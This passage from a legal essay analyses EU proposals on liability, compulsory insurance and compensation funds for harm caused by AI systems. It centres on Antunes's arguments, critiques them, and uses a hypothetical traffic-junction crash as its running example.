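The insurance market was still unsettled in 2026, and most of the recent evidence comes from the United States. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to business liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury". A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would adopt them.

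Other insurers have begun to sell explicit cover for AI. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a separate AI liability policy for small and medium-sized US businesses (Bacudo, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, 2026). It covers a firm's own losses and third-party claims when, for example, an AI tool exceeds its authority, produces unsafe output or discriminates. The cyber insurer Coalition announced policy additions that confirm and expand its AI cover (Insurance Journal, *Markets/Coverages*, 2026). In Britain, some insurers are replacing implied cover with explicit wording, while US insurers still focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

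The shortage of data that worried the Parliament persists. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date", as reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). The low count may also be misleading. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* that confirmed AI claims understate insurers' exposure because some losses fall under cyber, directors' and general liability policies.

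These developments show that some insurers will take on AI risks voluntarily, on terms they choose, but not that insurers would offer every operator of a high-risk system enough cover for strict liability up to €2 million. They also strengthen the case for specifying what a compulsory policy must include, because an operator could otherwise hold a general liability policy that excludes the accidents the law is meant to address. Broad exclusions could also lead to disputes over what caused a loss. Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's risk business, told Saini that AI would often be impossible to separate from the other causes.

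### What liability insurance leaves to the victim

Liability insurance, however generous, covers only what the operator owes. Antunes points out that victims who rely on it must still meet the conditions of liability. The city's insurer could raise any defence open to the city, and could refuse to pay the ten people injured at the junction if the records did not show whether the signals or a driver's mistake caused the crash.

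The Parliament suggested investigating whether insurance could cover the product instead of the responsible person. Victims might then not have to find the right defendant, but the draft's articles contain no such scheme. Article 4(4) protects the ten victims if a liable operator has no money, but not if they cannot establish that anyone is liable.

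## Paying victims without first establishing liability

Antunes wants to close this gap by separating two questions that liability law joins: whether the victim gets paid, and who should bear the cost. Following the Expert Group's 2019 report, he describes traditional liability as "anthropocentric" and "monocausal", meaning that it is based on the expectation that a single human act caused the harm. When an AI system causes harm, the immediate cause is an automated decision, to which several people and connected systems may have contributed.

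Antunes (2019), in *Inteligência artificial e responsabilidade civil*, illustrates the difficulty with a smoke detector in a smart home. The detector sends its readings to an application, which analyses them and can alert the fire brigade and open the doors. Different companies supply the detector, the analysis and the internet connection. If no alert arrives during a fire and nobody can find out what failed, the owner does not know which company to sue. Antunes is less worried about a delivery drone that falls on someone, because its operator and producer are already strictly liable.

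In paragraph 7 of the resolution, the European Parliament partly addressed the problem of tracing harm to a particular human decision by proposing to make everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk liable. Under the strict liability in Article 4 of the draft, the ten people injured at the junction would not need to know who wrote the faulty code, though they would still have to prove causation. The complaint about searching for a human culprit therefore applies mainly to fault-based liability.

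### Funds and electronic persons before 2020

In 2019, Antunes wanted insurance, or even social security, to take over the duty to compensate, funded mostly by the companies that produce the new technologies. His condition was that what these companies owed should depend on how seriously they were at fault, because insured companies might otherwise stop taking care.

The Parliament had already considered something similar in its February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics. As Antunes recounts, it asked the Commission to study compensation funds that would do more than cover uninsured robots. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund might receive limited liability in return. One fund could cover all smart autonomous robots, or each category could have its own, and contributors could pay once, when the robot reached the market, or regularly throughout its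 life. A registration number would let anyone dealing with a robot look up its fund, the contributors and the limits of the fund's liability.

Antunes said the Parliament did not make clear whether the wider role of the funds was to protect victims against insolvent insurers, pay for prevention or finance supervisory bodies. He also worried that limiting contributors' liability could come at the victim's expense.

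The 2017 resolution also raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The robot itself would owe the compensation, much as a company owes its own debts. Antunes thought that the robots of 2019 were not autonomous enough for this, so humans had to remain liable. He also rejected a simple choice between human and robot liability in the future, because even an autonomous robot can work for someone's benefit and under someone's supervision. But if no such link to a human could be found, he thought the law should make an electronic entity liable to the victim.

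He leaned towards fault-based liability for that entity, with its conduct measured against the best possible behaviour of a robot in the circumstances. He thought lawmakers have less reason to impose liability without fault when a machine has greater abilities than a human.

### What the Parliament kept

By 2020 the Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic persons. In paragraph 7 of its resolution, it reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, so there was no need to give the system legal personality.

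The resolution kept compensation funds only in recital 22, for two exceptional cases. The first was the temporary national fund for accidents whose costs far exceed the ceilings. The second was a fund for harm caused by a system that had no compulsory insurance because the Commission had not yet listed it as high-risk. The recital only suggested these funds to member states, and no article required anyone to create them. In paragraph 25, the European Parliament also rejected an EU compensation scheme "funded with public money" as a way to fill gaps in insurance.

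### The order of payment Antunes proposes

Antunes thinks the 2020 resolution lacks ambition and calls traditional liability an insufficient patch. His alternative has three steps:

1. An electronic person compensates the victim, using a system of financing set up for that purpose.
2. If no electronic person is liable and the system is high-risk, social security or an independent compensation fund pays. Operators of AI systems finance this payment, and the victim does not have to meet the conditions of liability.
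3. The people and companies responsible for the harm divide the cost among themselves under ordinary liability rules, using rights of recourse.

Ordinary liability would also continue to apply to systems that are not high-risk.

If the records from the junction did not show whether the signals or a driver caused the crash, the second step would probably still compensate the ten victims, because Antunes wants operators to bear the uncertainty about who or what caused the harm. The fund could then investigate and try to recover its money from the city, the software company or the driver. If it never found out what happened, its contributors would bear the loss.

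Antunes does not say what victims would have to prove to the fund. They would need to show some connection with a high-risk system, or operators would pay for every crash at a junction with AI signals. Lawmakers could require evidence that the system was running and could plausibly have caused the accident. That is much easier to prove than causation, but some claims would still depend on whether the victim could prove it.

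### The 2023 argument for a European fund

The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive gave Antunes a new reason to defend compensation funds. Victims' claims would still have depended on fault, but courts could have ordered defendants to disclose evidence and presumed fault if they refused. In some cases, courts could also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did.

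Antunes argues that this would have breached subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can do better. The Commission justified its proposal by the need to reduce differences between national laws. For dangerous activities, the main difference is between presumed fault and strict liability, which requires no fault. Portugal presumes fault, while Italy's equivalent rule has been developing into strict liability. The proposal would have left this difference in place, and its new tools would have changed little under either rule because they mainly help victims who have to prove fault themselves.

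The proposal would also have left a gap, because its presumption of causation covered only claims based on fault. In a country with strict liability for certain dangerous medical procedures, a patient injured by an AI system would not have benefited from the presumption, even though the system's opacity could make causation just as hard to prove.

This shows that the proposal would have done little for victims of high-risk systems, but not that it would have breached subsidiarity. Antunes infers from the wording of the EU treaty that EU action must bring clear benefits, but acknowledges that an earlier protocol containing that requirement is no longer in force. He also accepts that the proposal would have helped victims of lower-risk systems. Subsidiarity exists to restrain the EU, so a breach could equally be a reason to leave the matter to member states.

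Antunes suspects that large companies persuaded the Commission to postpone strict liability. In the Commission's public consultation, most of the 233 respondents who answered a question about harmonised strict liability favoured it, but most business associations and large companies did not. Almost all the small and medium-sized firms were in favour. This is some evidence against the Parliament's argument that strict liability would threaten small firms in particular, but only nine such firms answered.

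His second argument concerns the balance between innovation and precaution. The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a serious danger before science has confirmed it. In 2013, the heads of twelve multinational companies asked the EU to balance this principle with an "innovation principle", under which lawmakers would consider how precautionary rules affect innovation. Antunes sees this idea's influence on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI. The proposal required providers of high-risk systems to manage known and foreseeable risks, but allowed them to leave a residual risk that was "judged acceptable".

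Antunes could accept this preference for innovation in the safety rules if compensation later made up for the lack of precaution. He argues that society may choose to accept the risk of a new technology, but that this choice does not oblige an injured person to accept the damage.

He compares such victims to people whose property the state sacrifices for the public good. In a 2012 case about birds slaughtered to protect public health, a Portuguese court found that the owners had suffered a special loss, because all consumers benefited from the slaughter but only the owners lost their birds. Portuguese law compensates such losses even when the state has acted lawfully.

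Antunes considers strict liability for operators of high-risk systems justified but no longer sufficient, because someone must still identify a liable person, and that person still has defences. He wants a fund that pays quickly, without the conditions or exclusions of strict liability, so it would presumably pay even in cases of force majeure. He thinks the money should come at least partly from European public funds, in return for rules that help Europe compete in AI. Operators would also contribute, though he mentions this only in a footnote. The main source of finance has changed from producers in 2019 to operators in 2020 and, at least in part, to the public in 2023.

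### Objections to electronic persons

Mafalda Miranda Barbosa, a law professor at the University of Coimbra, disagrees with Antunes. In a 2020 article that he cites, she rejected electronic persons and gave compensation funds only a subsidiary role. In *IA, riscos e responsabilidade* (2024), she again praises the Parliament for abandoning the idea of making AI systems directly liable. She supports strict liability for harm caused by AI, but warns that the usual caps on compensation may leave some losses uncovered and that dispensing with fault has a moral drawback.

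Electronic persons are the weakest part of Antunes's alternative. An electronic person can pay only with money that someone else has provided. If the city and the software company gave their electronic person €1 million, the ten victims would recover a sixth of their combined losses of €6 million. If the law also released the city and the company from liability, the two would pay only €1 million for €6 million of harm. Lawmakers could require electronic persons to have enough assets or insurance to pay every claim in full, but the victims' protection would then come from that funding, and legal personality would add little beyond a convenient defendant.

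The fault standard that Antunes favoured in 2019 would make matters worse, because someone would have to establish that the signals had performed worse than the best possible system. In his 2020 critique, Antunes does not say whether an electronic person would be strictly liable. The remedy in his 2023 paper does not include electronic persons.

### Paying first or paying last

The arguments about funds are more evenly balanced. If a fund is a last resort, the ten victims must first sue the city and the company, and can turn to the fund only if they fail. The responsible parties then pay directly in more cases, and the fund stays small. If the fund pays first, the victims receive money sooner and the fund takes on the litigation. That is a strong reason to prefer Antunes's order when an injury keeps someone from working, but it matters much less when the damage is a dented car.

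The Parliament's objection to public funding applies to the 2023 version of the fund but not to the 2020 version, which operators would finance. The comparison with the slaughtered birds is not a convincing reply, because public authorities ordered the slaughter. With AI, they permit an activity from which private companies profit, as they do with cars. On Antunes's reasoning, taxpayers might also owe part of the cost of road accidents.

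A more practical argument for public money, which Antunes does not make, is that a temporary public contribution could keep a new fund solvent until enough operators had joined. If only 20 operators contributed equally, compensating the ten victims in full would cost each of them €300,000, compared with €3,000 each if 2,000 contributed. This argument would justify less public spending than Antunes's does.

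### Whether operators would still take care

A fund could weaken operators' incentive to prevent accidents, since they would owe contributions whether or not their own systems caused harm. Antunes replies that ordinary liability would still apply to claims for recourse, so a careless operator would eventually have to pay.

Recourse works only if the fund can identify the responsible party and that party can pay. But Antunes's main reason for a fund is that nobody may be able to identify the responsible party. The incentive created by recourse is therefore weakest in the cases for which he most wants the fund. A specialised fund, with its own experts and records of similar accidents, might still find causes that individual victims could not.

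The rule for recourse also affects operators' incentives. In 2023, Antunes suggested that harmonised rules on recourse could depend on a breach of due diligence, but left the details for another occasion. Under such a rule, a city that had monitored and updated its signals properly would repay nothing, even if they caused the crash, whereas Article 4 of the draft would make it liable up to the ceiling. Fault-based recourse would still give operators a reason to follow good procedures, but less reason to ask whether a dangerous system is worth using. Lawmakers could restore some of that incentive by charging higher contributions to operators whose systems cause more harm. Because compulsory liability insurance also spreads the cost of accidents, these incentives should be compared with those of insured operators, not those of operators who pay every claim themselves.

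### The boundary returns

Antunes criticised the Parliament for treating high-risk systems differently, but his own fund depends on the same distinction. Classification could matter even more under the fund than under the draft regulation, because only victims of high-risk systems would receive money without establishing liability. Other victims would still have to bring an ordinary claim.

The smoke detector is Antunes's clearest example of harm with no traceable cause, but the Expert Group did not consider smart home appliances candidates for strict liability, and a high-risk list might well leave them out. In that case the owner of the burnt house could not claim from the fund. A system's failures can be hard to trace even if the system is not especially dangerous. Limiting the fund to high-risk systems makes it easier to finance, but excludes some of the people whom Antunes uses to justify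 it.

In his 2023 paper, he says that victims of medium-risk and low-risk systems need less protection, and allows that harmonised liability for those systems could depend on a breach of due diligence. This adds to the tension because it is hard to reconcile with his 2020 argument that the features AI systems share justify strict liability for all of them.

Antunes does not work out contribution rates either. Operators could pay a flat fee, a share of their revenue or an amount based on their accident record, and each would distribute the cost differently. He also does not set benefit levels. He describes the payment as a social benefit, which could mean full compensation or a standard amount such as a fixed share of lost wages. A low standard amount could leave the ten victims worse off than a successful lawsuit would, unless they could also sue for the rest.

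*Analysis of the Resolution of the European Parliament from October 20th 2020* compares Article 6 of the draft regulation to a rule on workplace accidents, because the article requires certain benefits and leaves the method of calculating them to national law. A fund could start with a similar list of benefits, but would still need to decide whether to pay for pain and grief.

### After the 2022 proposal

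The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive proposal in 2025, after concluding that member states and the Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. That July, a study for the Parliament recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems. Adopting this recommendation would revive the central rule of the 2020 draft, a rule Antunes had come to regard as justified but insufficient.

The 2024 Product Liability Directive contains a more modest version of the fund. Article 8(5) allows member states to use or create compensation schemes for victims of defective products when no company can be held liable, or when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. Under the article, these schemes should preferably not rely on public revenue. Such a scheme would pay only as a last resort, as Barbosa prefers, and only for harm caused by a defective product. It would not help the ten victims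 if they could not show that the signals were defective.
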